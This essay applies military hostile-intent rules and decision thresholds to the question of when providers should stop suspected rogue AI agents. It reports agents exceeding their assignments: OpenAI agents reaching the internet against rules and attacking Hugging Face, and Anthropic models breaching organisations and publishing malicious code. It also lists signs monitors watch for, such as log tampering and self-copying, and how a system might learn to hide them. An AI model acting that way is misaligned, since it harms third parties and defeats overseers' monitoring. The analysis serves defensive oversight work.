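Most of these accounts have the same structure, and simple algebra makes it easier to see. Let *p* be the probability that a target is hostile, *H* the harm of hitting an innocent one, and *L* the loss from sparing a hostile one. Someone who acts will be wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *H*. Someone who holds back will be wrong with probability *p*, at an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Acting is the better choice when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, which rearranges to:

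*p* > *H* / (*H* + *L*)

Only the ratio of *H* to *L* matters, not the units. Suppose a provider is deciding whether to make a customer log in again because the customer's AI agent may have gone rogue. If the agent is innocent, the customer loses a minute. If it is rogue and the provider does nothing, it may steal passwords. With *H* = 1 and *L* = 9, the threshold is 1/10, so the provider should require the login if it thinks the agent is more than 10 per cent likely to be rogue.

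Now suppose the provider is considering cutting the power to an entire data centre that also runs a hospital's records. The harm of a mistake is much greater, and the benefit may be smaller than it looks because the agent may already have copied itself elsewhere. With *H* = 20 and *L* = 5, the threshold is 20/25, or 80 per cent. If the provider estimates a 40 per cent chance that the agent is rogue, it should require the login but leave the power on.

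The inequality that Schmitt and Schauss propose reduces to this rule if the weapon is equally likely to kill the target whether or not the attacker has identified it correctly. *L* is then the value of the intended effect multiplied by the probability that the target's death will bring it about. Suppose that killing the wrong man does 20 units of harm and that paralysing the enemy's command is worth 60. If the commander's death is 90 per cent likely to cause the paralysis, *L* is 54 and the threshold is 27 per cent. If a deputy is ready to take over, the likelihood may be only 10 per cent, which makes *L* 6 and the threshold 77 per cent. The attacker then needs much better evidence of who is in the building to justify the strike, even though the available evidence is the same.

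Haque's view changes the weights. If a mistaken attack would kill one person and holding back would let one person die, *H* and *L* are equal and the threshold is 50 per cent. If killing counts as four times as bad as letting die, the threshold rises to 80 per cent. The formula cannot settle which weighting is right, but it shows that the dispute is about how to weigh the harms. The formula also leaves out Haque's second requirement, that the evidence must be substantial, since a probability of 60 per cent may come from a single informant or from a month of surveillance.

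### Checking first

The rule compares acting with leaving the target alone, but there is usually time for another look. Suppose a drone crew thinks there is a 0.6 probability that a van approaching a base is carrying a bomb. Destroying an innocent van would do a harm of 60, and letting a real bomb through would do a harm of 100. The expected harm is 0.4 × 60, or 24, if the crew fires now and 0.6 × 100, or 60, if it leaves the van alone, so firing is the better of these two options.

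A second drone could look inside the van. Assume for now that it would show for certain whether there is a bomb. If there is, the van will get closer during the delay, for a harm of 30. If there isn't, the delay does no harm. The expected harm of checking is therefore 0.6 × 30 = 18, compared with 24 for firing immediately. The two options are equal when the harm from delay is 40, because 0.6 × 40 = 24. Above 40, the crew does better to fire at once.

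Being able to check therefore raises the threshold for firing without checking. If the crew can only fire at the van or hold fire, the threshold is 60/160, or 37.5 per cent. If it can check, the harm from the delay replaces *L* in the formula, because delay is all the crew risks by looking again. The threshold for firing immediately is then 60/90, or 67 per cent. A crew that is 60 per cent sure has enough evidence to fire only if it can't check.

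Checks are rarely perfect, and even modest error rates can erase their benefit. Suppose the second drone misses one bomb in ten and mistakes one innocent van in ten for a bomb. Even after checking, the crew would let some bombs through and destroy some innocent vans. The expected loss from checking rises from 18 to 24.6, slightly worse than firing at once. A slow check that is often wrong may be worse than no check, particularly if the suspect can influence the result. An investigator who spends two days reading logs that a rogue system has edited may end up more confident in a worse estimate.

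The law favours checking more strongly than this arithmetic does. The duty to verify continues even after an attacker is certain enough to attack. Schmitt and Schauss read the law as treating a precaution as infeasible only when its military disadvantage, including any danger to soldiers who must get close enough to see the target, is *excessive* compared with the risk to civilians. If the military disadvantage of delay in the van example were 45, its expected value would be 27, and the expected harm to innocent people would be 24. The crew would probably still have to check, because 27 is larger than 24 but hardly excessive.

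In a data centre, the risk of delay depends on what the suspected agent can do in the meantime. Watching an agent for an afternoon carries little risk if it is summarising documents on a machine with no outside connection. An agent collecting passwords may gain a new way to escape every few minutes. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were back on the internet within a day of the evaluations resuming, so a week of careful analysis with the agents still running would have been risky. The provider may be able to reduce this risk by restricting the agent during the investigation, and soldiers at a checkpoint may have a similar option.

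### When hostile systems are rare

All of this depends on having a reasonable estimate of *p*, and people often get that badly wrong when what they are looking for is rare. Suppose one workload in 10,000 is hostile, and a monitoring tool detects 99 per cent of hostile workloads and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. If the tool flags a customer's workload, the chance that it is hostile is about 1 per cent, though many people would guess that it is almost certainly hostile.

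Out of a million workloads, 100 are hostile, and the tool flags 99 of them. The other 999,900 are harmless, and the tool flags 1 per cent of those, or 9,999. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms are correct, so the chance that any one alarm is right is about 1 per cent. The tool is still useful, because a flagged workload is about 98 times as likely to be hostile as one picked at random. But 1 per cent is well below the 10 per cent threshold for requiring a customer to log in again, let alone the 80 per cent threshold for cutting the power.

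The tool's designers would have to cut its false alarms to about one in 1,100 harmless workloads for 10 per cent of its alarms to be correct, and to about one in 40,000 for 80 per cent to be correct. Improving the detection rate would hardly help. If the tool caught every hostile workload but still flagged 1 per cent of the harmless ones, only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

Combining evidence is usually easier. If a second tool of the same quality also flags the workload, the probability that it is hostile rises to about 50 per cent, and a third raises it to about 99 per cent. This works only if the tools' errors are independent. Three tools that read the same log file may all misread the same odd but innocent entry, and a system that forges the log can fool all three. At least one check should therefore use evidence from outside the suspected system's control.

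How far an alarm can be trusted also depends heavily on the share of runs assumed to be rogue beforehand. One in 10,000 might be reasonable for a cloud provider's ordinary customers, although nobody knows the real rate. It would be far too low for agents in a test of hacking ability, especially after colleagues had seen agents in the same company reaching the internet against the rules. If one such run in ten were rogue, an alarm from the same tool would be right about 92 per cent of the time. OpenAI's on-call staff should therefore have treated the alert of 27 June as much stronger evidence than the same alert about an ordinary customer.

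A provider with many customers cannot avoid the problem by investigating every alarm at length. If each of the 10,098 alarms took an hour, the work would occupy about five people for a year.

### The "Robot Insurgency" exercise

RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise gives some idea of what officials would want to know before acting against a rogue AI. Smith and colleagues published an account of it in October 2025, about nine months before the attack on Hugging Face. In the two-hour exercise, which requires no preparation, participants play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee and recommend a response to the president. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor.

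In the first turn, a cyberattack hits autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks occur around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, participants learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have since spread through digital systems worldwide and taken over some factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

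RAND ran the exercise four times from spring 2025, with 11 to 14 people each time. The question of who had carried out the attack dominated the first turn. If it was China, participants considered it an act of war and wanted to move quickly to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help immediately to secure networks and stop the agents spreading. Smith and colleagues report that participants considered these responses mutually exclusive, since a country cannot easily prepare to fight China while asking for its close cooperation.

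The simple threshold rule does not fit this situation well, because it covers only whether a suspect is hostile. Suppose the participants had put the probability of a Chinese attack at 40 per cent, and of terrorists and a rogue AI at 30 per cent each. China would be the most likely culprit, but mobilising against it would have a 60 per cent chance of being a mistake, and might well be the worst possible one. How much harm the mistake would do depends on which of the other explanations is true.

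Participants dealt with this partly by looking for what they called no-regret responses, which made sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Under the threshold rule, *H* is low for these actions under every explanation. Even so, isolating a data centre would cut off everyone who depends on it, and participants worried that they could not estimate the wider economic and social effects of emergency measures.

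They also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming. Uncertainty about this pushed them towards more aggressive and preventive action, even if disruptive. The formula predicts this, because expecting further attacks increases *L* and lowers the threshold. It is also a reason for caution, since fear of another attack can justify almost anything if nobody asks how likely it is.

Participants also asked more practical questions about which systems were most vulnerable, whether the government could shut down some without shutting down all of them, and whether the companies that built them would cooperate. In the second turn, they wanted to understand the AI's motives and how to communicate with it. They asked for ways to quickly establish who owned an AI agent and whether an attack was deliberate. They also suggested that the government develop rules of engagement for such novel threats,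 though Smith and colleagues do not report any proposals for what the rules should contain.

The exercise is weak evidence about how much certainty officials would demand. In the second turn, the organisers told participants that rogue AI agents were responsible, so nobody had to decide whether a 60 or 90 per cent chance was enough to act on. In July 2026, much of the difficulty was working out who was responsible, and OpenAI took nine days to trace the attack to its own agents.

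The groups were also small and uneven. Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts from RAND or other organisations. One group had only one current or former official, while another was made up entirely of officials. The organisers made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs, which may explain some of the differences between groups. Smith and colleagues describe the results as an initial view. The results are useful mainly as a list of questions that intelligent people ask under pressure, and attribution came up in every run.

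### Losses without a limit

An obvious objection to applying this arithmetic to rogue AI is that nobody can measure *H* or *L*, and the worst outcomes people discuss include human extinction. A threshold of 37.5 per cent may sound scientific even though it rests on two invented numbers. Someone who has already decided to act can choose numbers that support the decision, and the calculation will make it look more respectable. Schmitt and Schauss make a similar point about war, where they think the factors cannot be clearly quantified.

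The objection becomes more serious if *L* has no upper limit. As *L* grows, *H*/(*H* + *L*) falls towards zero, so anyone who treats the loss as infinite would have to accept any action against any AI system on the slightest suspicion. A provider that followed this rule would end up shutting down every customer. Acting wrongly may also cause large losses. In RAND's exercise, treating a rogue AI's attack as a Chinese one could have started a war between nuclear powers. Some participants also thought that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI-enabled attacks, so shutting down too much could remove that defence. If both *H* and *L* are infinite, the formula gives no answer.

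Part of the trouble comes from misreading *L*, which is the loss that acting now would avoid and may be far smaller than the worst possible loss. If a rogue system is already running on a thousand machines, closing one account will do little to prevent a catastrophe, however large. Schmitt and Schauss include the same connection between a strike and its effect in their inequality. Reading *L* correctly does not remove the problem entirely, because there may be a moment when the only copy is on a single machine and stopping it would prevent everything that follows, and the evidence is likely to be weakest then.

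Precise numbers are often unnecessary. If the harm of a wrong login request is 1 and the loss it could avoid is between 9 and 999, the threshold is between 10 per cent and 0.1 per cent, so an investigator who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an agent is rogue should make the request. For a shutdown with *H* = 20 and *L* between 5 and 500, the threshold could be anywhere from 80 per cent to 4 per cent, so a 30 per cent suspicion may or may not be enough. At that level of suspicion, the shutdown is justified if the avoidable loss is more than about 2.3 times the harm of a mistake, and people can sensibly discuss whether it is without agreeing on an exact figure.

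It also helps for a provider to decide in advance how bad it would be to suspend a bank's account by mistake, and how much worse it would be to leave a password-stealing AI running. In an emergency, its staff would then only need to estimate how likely the suspect is to be rogue. Setting the figures early removes some of the temptation to adjust them to justify a particular shutdown.

When the possible loss is very large and the evidence is very weak, the better safeguard is a minimum standard of evidence like the one in the law of war. Haque's version, which requires enough evidence to justify a belief, seems a reasonable condition for drastic steps such as cutting power to a region. It would mean accepting a small chance of a disaster that an earlier shutdown might have prevented, but without it, anyone who could describe a frightening enough outcome could demand a shutdown. Weak evidence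 of a possible catastrophe is a much better reason to watch a system closely, and to pay in advance for checks that take minutes instead of days, than to shut it down.

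## Hostile act and hostile intent

Troops can positively identify a target without knowing who the person is. Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016) cites a US Army handbook on Afghanistan that gives two ways to do this. Soldiers may establish that somebody belongs to a known enemy group, or they may see the person commit a hostile act or show hostile intent. A soldier who watches a stranger aim a rocket launcher at his patrol doesn't need to learn the man's name or rank before firing.

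### The definitions

The American definitions come from the standing rules of engagement of June 2005. The Department of Defense (2023) released them under the Freedom of Information Act with many passages blacked out. The rules were still current in 2020, according to *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter in the US Army's handbook for its operational lawyers.

A **hostile act** is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people or property designated in US orders. It includes force used directly to stop or hinder US forces in their duties, such as recovering their own personnel.

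**Hostile intent** is the threat of imminent use of force against any of these, or the threat of force to stop or hinder US forces in their duties.

US troops at any level may decide whether a use of force is imminent, based on all the facts and circumstances known to US forces at the time. Imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous".

A gunman who fires at a patrol commits a hostile act. If he is still raising his rifle, he shows hostile intent. A mortar crew that needs ten more minutes to set up probably shows it too, because the attack is imminent even though it is not immediate. The rules set no limit on how far off an imminent attack can be. Someone buying parts for a bomb he may plant next month is presumably too far from an attack, but only the ordinary meaning of "imminent" excludes him.

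The definition of hostile intent concerns a threat, although the word "intent" suggests a state of mind. A man who hates the soldiers at a checkpoint but walks quietly past them shows no hostile intent.

A unit commander has the right and the duty to defend the unit against hostile acts and demonstrated hostile intent. The commander may also restrict how individual members defend themselves. Troops may use more force than the attacker, but no more than a decisive response requires, and only while the hostile act or intent continues. They may pursue an attacker who is still a threat.

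The sections of the rules on ships and aircraft tell commanders to identify hostile intent using their best judgment and the available information, including intelligence and the political situation. They also warn that no list will define hostile intent in every case. Censors removed the examples that followed. A similar appendix on space operations includes a chart of examples that may indicate hostile intent, alone or in combination, and warns commanders not to treat it as a checklist.

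The released text on aircraft gives more detail on innocent explanations. Before firing at an aircraft in self-defence, commanders should consider whether it is a civilian flight, whether its crew is lost, in distress or trying to defect, whether it has been hijacked, and whether anyone is flying it. An interceptor pilot sent to inspect it must avoid startling the people on board, since a frightened crew may do something that looks hostile.

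### From a speeding car to a finding of intent

The Harvard clinic breaks hostile intent into three elements: there is a threat of force, it is directed at US forces or others they protect, and the force is imminent. At a checkpoint, soldiers usually have to infer all three from how somebody drives.

Suppose a car approaches a checkpoint faster than the others. This means little, because plenty of drivers are in a hurry. A sign tells drivers to slow down, and the car does not. A soldier points a laser at the road in front of the car, then at its windscreen, and the car keeps coming. The warnings may stop an innocent driver, but they also provide evidence, because a bomber would not stop. If the car still comes on, the soldier may conclude that the driver means to attack. An army lawyer told the clinic that when a driver continues after a warning shot, soldiers think "they've seen my shot,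 they know my rules", and conclude that the driver is breaking them on purpose.

This reasoning assumes that the driver noticed the warning, understood it, was able to stop and chose not to. It also assumes that an attack is the most likely reason for that choice. Any of these assumptions can be wrong. Soldiers told the clinic about drivers who had never seen a checkpoint, had lost their brakes, had the radio on, were using a phone, were drunk, or were driving without their glasses. One man was taking a pregnant woman to hospital. An officer estimated that "nine times out of ten" the person who came too close wasn't paying attention.

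Bombers are also rare, so most drivers who ignore a warning will be innocent, just as most alarms about rare hostile workloads are false. If one car in 5,000 carries a bomb and one innocent driver in 100 ignores the warning, about 50 innocent drivers will ignore it for every bomber who does. A second or third warning may get a distracted driver's attention, but a driver whose brakes have failed won't stop for any of them. A soldier who counts three ignored warnings as three independent pieces of evidence will therefore be far too confident that the driver is a bomber.

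### Civilians killed on weak signs

Erica Gaston (2017), in *When Looks Could Kill*, used more than 75 interviews with soldiers, lawyers and observers to study how American, British, French and German forces applied these ideas in Afghanistan. She reports that troops killed civilians for coming too close to convoys, for tending crops or irrigation ditches that looked like places to bury a bomb, and for running away. Some soldiers shot people who ran from night raids on their homes because they interpreted running as a tactical manoeuvre.

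A British journalist on patrol with US soldiers in Helmand saw them shoot a man who was crossing a river with a yellow plastic container. Afghans carry water in such containers, but insurgents also use them to make bombs. The man had no weapon or bomb-making materials. According to the journalist, the soldiers then asked for permission to shoot whoever came to collect the body, and their superiors refused.

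Gaston also asked a former senior US commander about a woman who shines a light at soldiers breaking into her home at night. The commander thought this was hostile intent, because she was making them visible to the enemy. He added that he couldn't tell a man from a woman through night-vision goggles. A woman in her position may have no safe response, since she would probably reach for a light if she thought the intruders were burglars.

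The Harvard clinic found similar cases in Pentagon press releases. In March 2010, troops searching for a Taliban commander in Wardak province called on everyone to come out, then found a man inside a building and killed him after he did something they took as a sign of hostile intent. He turned out to be elderly, and the release did not describe what he had done.

Nobody has published a count of civilians killed because of mistakes about hostile intent. The nearest figures come from the United Nations mission in Afghanistan, which recorded 2,931 civilians killed by Afghan government forces and their allies from 2008 to 2013. About 70 per cent died in three kinds of operation in which troops often have to judge intent.

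| Type of operation | Civilians killed, 2008–2013 |
|---|---|
| Air strikes | 1,513 |
| Searches and night raids (no figures for 2008) | 332 |
| Incidents at checkpoints and around convoys | 205 |

Some of these deaths had nothing to do with hostile intent. The first row, for instance, includes deaths from planned air strikes on known commanders. Better evidence for the link comes from a 2013 study by the US military's own analysts, which found that misidentification was the primary cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan and often resulted from mistaken perceptions of hostile intent.

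The two critical studies are not fully independent, because Gaston used interviews from the clinic's earlier project as well as her own. Both studies quote someone, probably the same former UN official, who called hostile intent "one of the main drivers" of the civilian casualties US forces caused.

### Is the wording to blame?

The clinic first objects that the definition leaves too much to individual judgment. It requires soldiers to assess all the facts and circumstances but does not specify which ones matter. A Marine lawyer told the clinic, "You know it when you see it." Brigadier General Richard Gross, then the senior lawyer for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said hostile intent would "look different to everybody".

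The clinic also considers the American idea of imminence too broad. Earlier versions of the standing rules did not include the statement that imminent need not mean immediate. NATO's rules define an imminent attack as "manifest, instant and overwhelming". An army lawyer who served in Afghanistan and Iraq thought the American wording, read literally, "almost goes to infinity".

The same 2005 document contains an alternative in its rules for operations inside the United States, which treat someone as an imminent threat if they have the capability to kill or seriously injure and also demonstrate the intent to do so. A handbook that international experts published in Sanremo in 2009 has a similar test. Requiring soldiers to consider capability separately might have helped the man with the container, because he had no obvious way to hurt anyone at that moment. It would help drivers much less,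 since any car may contain a bomb and even one without a bomb can run somebody over.

Changing the definition may also matter less than changing what soldiers do. Deaths at checkpoints and around convoys fell from 45 in 2010 to 14 in 2012, when commanders introduced new procedures for these encounters. The definition had not changed. Deaths rose to 31 in 2013, but Afghan forces caused most of them. These figures are only suggestive, because they are small and the UN did not adjust them for the number of troops or patrols. They do show that the number of deaths can vary under the same broad definition.

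### Self-defence and the authority to attack

Gary Corn (2016), in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?*, argues that the standing rules confuse self-defence with the authority to attack in war. When he published the article, he was the senior lawyer at US Cyber Command and had worked on a draft revision of the standing rules. Geoffrey Corn, who proposed the scale of evidence based on American criminal procedure, is a different author.

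In armed conflict, soldiers may attack enemy fighters who threaten nobody at that moment, whereas self-defence allows force only against an actual or imminent threat. Proportionality also means something different in self-defence, where it limits soldiers to the force needed to end the threat.

Corn cites the second battle of Fallujah in 2004 as a case where self-defence rules in effect allowed Marines to attack a class of people on sight. Under their orders, no force had been declared hostile, so the Marines could fire only in self-defence. But the orders also treated people openly carrying weapons in the area as demonstrating a hostile act or intent, unless there was evidence to the contrary, and allowed the Marines to attack them.

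Corn traces the confusion to the Cold War. The 1981 rules, from which the current ones derive, were written for navy captains who had to decide whether a Soviet vessel was about to start a war. At sea, an attack on one warship could amount to an attack on the country, so the drafters drew on the right of national self-defence in the United Nations Charter. The Pentagon later extended these terms to all US forces. Corn thinks they fit badly on land, where a soldier guarding a food store from a hungry crowd may need to defend himself even though the crowd is not attacking the United States.

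He reports that some units drew insurgents out so they could claim self-defence. He also describes paratroopers who arrived in Haiti for earthquake relief in 2010 with an aggressive view of self-defence learned in Afghanistan.

Corn accepts that the vast majority of these engagements were justifiable under the law of armed conflict. His objection is therefore less serious for a battle such as Fallujah, where soldiers who gave the wrong legal reason for firing may still have had a valid one. It is more serious away from the battlefield, where self-defence may be the only authority they have. In March 2016 a US air strike killed an estimated 150 alleged fighters at a training camp in Somalia. Gaston notes that officials justified it as self-defence against a planned attack on African Union troops whom American forces were supporting. A standard that covers both a man raising a rifle and a camp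 of 150 people does little to restrain the use of force.

### Why the military wants a broad standard

Restrictive rules have also contributed to deaths. In October 1983 a bomber drove into the Marine compound at Beirut airport and killed 241 American servicemen. As Corn records, the Pentagon's commission of inquiry concluded that the rules of engagement had contributed to a state of mind that left the force less ready for the attack. In 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS *Stark* and killed 37 sailors. The official investigation found that the existing rules were sufficient for the ship to defend itself, but some disagreed, and the Joint Chiefs strengthened the self-defence rules the following year. By then the US cruiser *Vincennes* had made the opposite mistake and shot down an Iranian airliner.

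Soldiers who fought in Afghanistan gave Gaston more recent reasons against a narrow standard. An insurgent can set off a roadside bomb with a telephone, so the only visible sign before the explosion may be a man making a call. Soldiers who must wait until an attack is immediate may have no time to stop it. Taliban fighters had learned that some foreign troops would not fire at an unarmed man, so they dropped their weapons after shooting. One British soldier thought a narrow standard made it much more likely that his comrades would be killed.

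A narrow standard can also leave civilians unprotected. A human rights investigator told Gaston that French troops in the Central African Republic in 2013 and 2014 had orders that left them little scope to intervene, and that armed gangs realised this and kept killing people in front of them.

Most European forces define self-defence more narrowly, as a response to attacks that are under way or about to happen. Their rules may also allow them to fire on less immediate threats, such as a man laying a mine, but this counts as offensive force and needs separate authorisation. American troops always have the authority to respond to hostile intent. In Afghanistan, commanders restricted the authorisation to use offensive force for many European soldiers, and some soldiers held back because they feared prosecution at home.

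These examples justify firing before an attacker pulls the trigger, but they don't justify a definition with no limit on how far off the expected attack can be. For example, a definition could require soldiers to expect an attack before they have another chance to prevent it. A soldier could then shoot someone about to detonate a bomb by phone, but not a farmer who could be followed, questioned or watched for another hour.

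A broad permission also doesn't oblige anyone to use it. A German commander told Gaston that he urged his soldiers to consider other explanations for the behaviour they saw. Someone digging might be planting a bomb or clearing an irrigation ditch, and a man on a phone might be calling his mother. Considering other explanations is useful for anyone who has to judge intent from behaviour, because people tend to look for facts that confirm their fears.

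### Spying and sabotage in cyberspace

Telling a spy from an attacker is even harder on a computer network. A spy who wants to read a power company's files and a saboteur who wants to switch off the electricity will both steal a password, gain more access, map the network and leave a hidden way back in. Their behaviour may differ only at the last step, which can take seconds. The test of capability and intent helps little, because the spy is also capable of doing damage once inside.

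Imminence is just as hard to judge, because an intruder in a power grid could cut the power this afternoon or keep the access for ten years without using it. A government that treats every intrusion as the start of an attack may respond to ordinary espionage with an act of war, but one that waits for proof may not get it until the power is out.

An intruder's choice of target sometimes reveals its intent. In February 2024 US agencies said they had high confidence that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, was positioning itself in American infrastructure networks to disrupt them later. They reasoned that its targets and pattern of behaviour did not fit ordinary spying, since a water utility, for example, has few secrets worth stealing. This inference is sensible, but it works only when the victim is of little interest to spies, so it would not help a defence ministry.

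The standing rules have a section on computer networks, but the Department of Defense blacked out most of it. The surviving fragments mention identifying the source of a hostile act, and affecting the systems of adversaries and intermediaries "temporarily and minimally". The rules for space similarly give preference to effects that are localised, temporary and reversible. Another surviving passage requires combatant commanders to submit a deception plan to the Joint Chiefs for review if other countries could interpret it as a sign of hostile intent.

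Preferring reversible effects is useful whenever intent is unclear. A network operator who locks out an intruder protects the power supply whether the intruder is a spy or a saboteur, and can restore access if the intruder turns out to be a maintenance contractor.

### Can intent be read from an AI's conduct?

People disagree about whether an AI system can intend anything. An obvious attraction of the military standard is that it may allow defenders to avoid the question. The argument can be put like this:

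1. Hostile intent is a threat, and soldiers judge it from conduct and circumstances.
2. Defenders can judge an AI system's conduct and circumstances in the same way.
3. To decide whether to stop a system, defenders need to predict what it will do, and they can do this without knowing whether it has aims.
4. They can therefore find that an AI system shows hostile intent without any theory of its mind.

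Under the American definition, soldiers judge only conduct, but in practice they also make assumptions about what a person is thinking. The soldier at the checkpoint assumes that the driver saw the laser, understood it and would have stopped if he valued his life. Ignoring the laser is informative only because of these assumptions. Similarly, if an AI agent carries on after a provider sends it a warning, the provider needs to know whether the agent received the message, whether its instructions told it to ignore messages from strangers, and whether it would try to avoid being shut down. The agent doesn't have to be conscious for these questions to apply, but the provider does need some account of how it processes information.

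The standing rules also allow for dangers that involve no hostile intent. Separate instructions cover hijacked and derelict aircraft, because the crew no longer controls where the aircraft is going. A malfunctioning AI agent may be closer to a derelict aircraft than to an enemy one. Defenders may have to stop it anyway, but they would be mistaken to expect it to hide or retaliate.

An AI system's conduct is in some ways easier to interpret than a driver's. A provider may have a record of every command an agent has run, and many agents also write out their reasoning. In July 2026, the agents that attacked Hugging Face acknowledged in writing that the company was outside their assignment. However, an agent may be able to alter the record, and its written reasoning may not accurately reflect what produces its behaviour.

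Interpreting the record is harder. Foreign soldiers in Afghanistan judged unfamiliar people's conduct by what it would have meant at home, and they took years to learn which suspicious-looking habits were ordinary, such as digging at night to water crops. People have had much less time to learn the habits of AI agents, and security staff can make a similar mistake because most of the signs they look for come from experience with human criminals. A person who tries a blocked connection 500 times probably wants very badly to get in, but a program may do the same because its designer told it to retry after every failure.

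A defender who doesn't know a system's aims can predict its next few actions more easily than its later ones. An agent that has stolen three passwords in the last ten minutes will probably steal a fourth, whatever the reason, and this is enough to justify suspending its account. Predicting what it will do next week depends more on knowing its aims. OpenAI and METR explained the July agents' motive differently, and their explanations would have led to different predictions. If the agents wanted the test's solutions, locking those up might have ended the problem. If they wanted to learn how the scorer worked, they would probably have kept looking elsewhere.

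The argument therefore supports quick, reversible measures, and gets weaker as the measures become more drastic. Defenders who want to delete a model, or warn other companies that every copy of it is dangerous, are predicting how it will behave in situations they have not seen. To make that prediction, they need some idea of what it is trying to do.

The European arrangement suggests one way to divide these decisions. Anyone running a network could have standing authority to stop an agent that is breaking in or about to, just as every soldier may respond to immediate fire. If the agent's conduct is more ambiguous, such as gathering information about the network, the operator could monitor it more closely straight away but would need a senior person's approval for anything disruptive. This might be slower than the American approach, though in a company the senior person may be quick to reach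 by phone.

### The breaches during Anthropic's tests

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The models involved were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. A malicious software package that Mythos 5 put on PyPI, a public library of Python code, ran on 15 systems.

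The models' aims hardly mattered at first to the people who ran those 15 systems. Malicious code was running on their machines, and removing it was the right response whether it came from a criminal, a government or a test. Running such code on someone else's machines corresponds to a hostile act, although lawyers would probably not call it a use of force. A defender who can see a harmful act under way does not also need to find hostile intent.

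Anthropic needed to know more because it had to decide whether the models were safe to use elsewhere. A model told to attack practice targets might mistake a real company for one of them. The fault would then lie mainly in the test, and correcting the configuration might be enough. But a model might also recognise that the company was real and carry on because breaking in would complete the task. This would be much more worrying, since the same model might ignore other limits when working for a customer. Both explanations fit the same package on the same 15 systems. The misconfigured tests make an honest mistake more plausible but do not establish it.

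The definition of rogue AI is also hard to apply here. The models were outside their developer's control in the sense that nobody at Anthropic had meant them to attack these organisations. But they did so during tests that Anthropic had set, so they may have been following their instructions as they understood them. An outside investigator who saw only the intrusions could not have distinguished this case from an escaped AI or a human hacker using an AI.

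Developers can examine intent more directly than an army can, because they can rerun the situation. After a shooting at a checkpoint, soldiers cannot find out whether the driver would have stopped if his brakes had worked. A developer can put the same model back in the same situation hundreds of times, tell it in half the runs that the target is a real company, and count how often it stops. If it nearly always stops when told, an honest mistake becomes the more likely explanation. The result would still need caution, because a model that recognises the experiment as a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

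### Choosing the warning signs

A list of warning signs in AI agents' conduct is more useful if it also gives a less alarming interpretation of each sign. The table below applies the German commander's question to conduct that a network operator might notice. The table is an inference from military practice, and nobody has tested it.

| What the operator sees | Why it is worrying | What else it could be | Where to check |
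|---|---|---|---|
| An agent tries other routes after a connection is blocked | It may be looking for a way around its limits | Software that retries automatically | The agent's instructions and program code |
| An agent collects passwords that its task does not need | It may be preparing to get into other systems | A security test that somebody authorised | The customer, by telephone |
| An agent rents servers or starts extra copies of itself | It may be making itself harder to stop | A large job that needs more computing power | The server company's bills |
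| An agent alters its own activity log | It may be hiding something | An attempt to get a better score from an automated marker | A copy of the log that the agent cannot edit |
| Agents that should be separate exchange messages | They may be coordinating | A shared folder that an engineer left open by mistake | The network's settings before the agents started |

Signs that could share an innocent cause should count only once. An authorised security test could explain password collection, new routes into a network and extra servers, so an operator who sees all three should call the customer before counting them as separate signs.

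Each sign's value depends on how often it appears in harmless agents as well as rogue ones. Developers could measure the rate among harmless agents during ordinary use. The rate among rogue agents is much harder to estimate, because few cases are known and the events of 2026 involved tests of hacking ability, which may not resemble what happens in a bank or a hospital.

Operators also have to agree in advance on what a sign means, or they may notice one and carry on, as OpenAI's staff did after the alert of 27 June 2026.

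Publishing the list of warning signs can also make them easier to evade. Taliban fighters changed their behaviour once they knew what would stop foreign soldiers from firing. A published list may end up in an AI system's training data, and a capable system could learn to avoid showing the signs. Governments keep their examples of hostile behaviour secret for this reason. Companies could do the same with some of theirs, but then outsiders could not check whether the signs were any good, and smaller firms that run AI agents would have to work out their own.

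## Status and conduct: declaring a whole force hostile

Once a US authority has declared a force hostile, US troops may attack its members because they belong to it, without waiting for a hostile act or a sign of hostile intent. *Rules of Engagement*, the chapter in the US Army's legal handbook, describes the basis for attack as shifting "from conduct to status". A soldier in a declared hostile force is a target even while he is asleep in his barracks.

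### What a declaration changes

Under the standing rules, US authorities may declare terrorists or any civilian, paramilitary or military force hostile. The handbook describes this power as limited, but doesn't reprint the appendix that sets out who holds it. A week after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress authorised the president to use force against whoever he determined was responsible. *Like Playing Whack-A-Mole Without a Mallet*, a 2011 article by Maxwell, then a US Army lawyer, explains that in the conflict with al-Qaeda the president decides under this law which terrorists are enemy belligerents. Soldiers learn about a declaration through their orders, and often from a pocket card that lists the hostile forces.

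After a force is declared hostile, soldiers must still be reasonably certain that the person they are aiming at belongs to it. They must spare members who are surrendering or are too wounded or sick to fight. Commanders must still consider the harm to bystanders.

Declaring a force hostile cannot override the law of armed conflict. If a general declared the enemy's postal service hostile, its staff would not become lawful targets as a result.

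### Groups without uniforms

The rule works well against a regular army. Soldiers wear uniforms, so their enemies can usually recognise them at a distance. Membership also predicts what they will do, because a soldier who is asleep tonight will fight tomorrow if ordered to. This is the main reason for allowing an attack on someone who poses no immediate threat.

Maxwell points out that members of groups such as al-Qaeda deliberately wear ordinary clothes. If soldiers cannot see who is a member, they have to infer it from what people do. Status and conduct then become hard to separate as grounds for attack, because conduct is the evidence of status.

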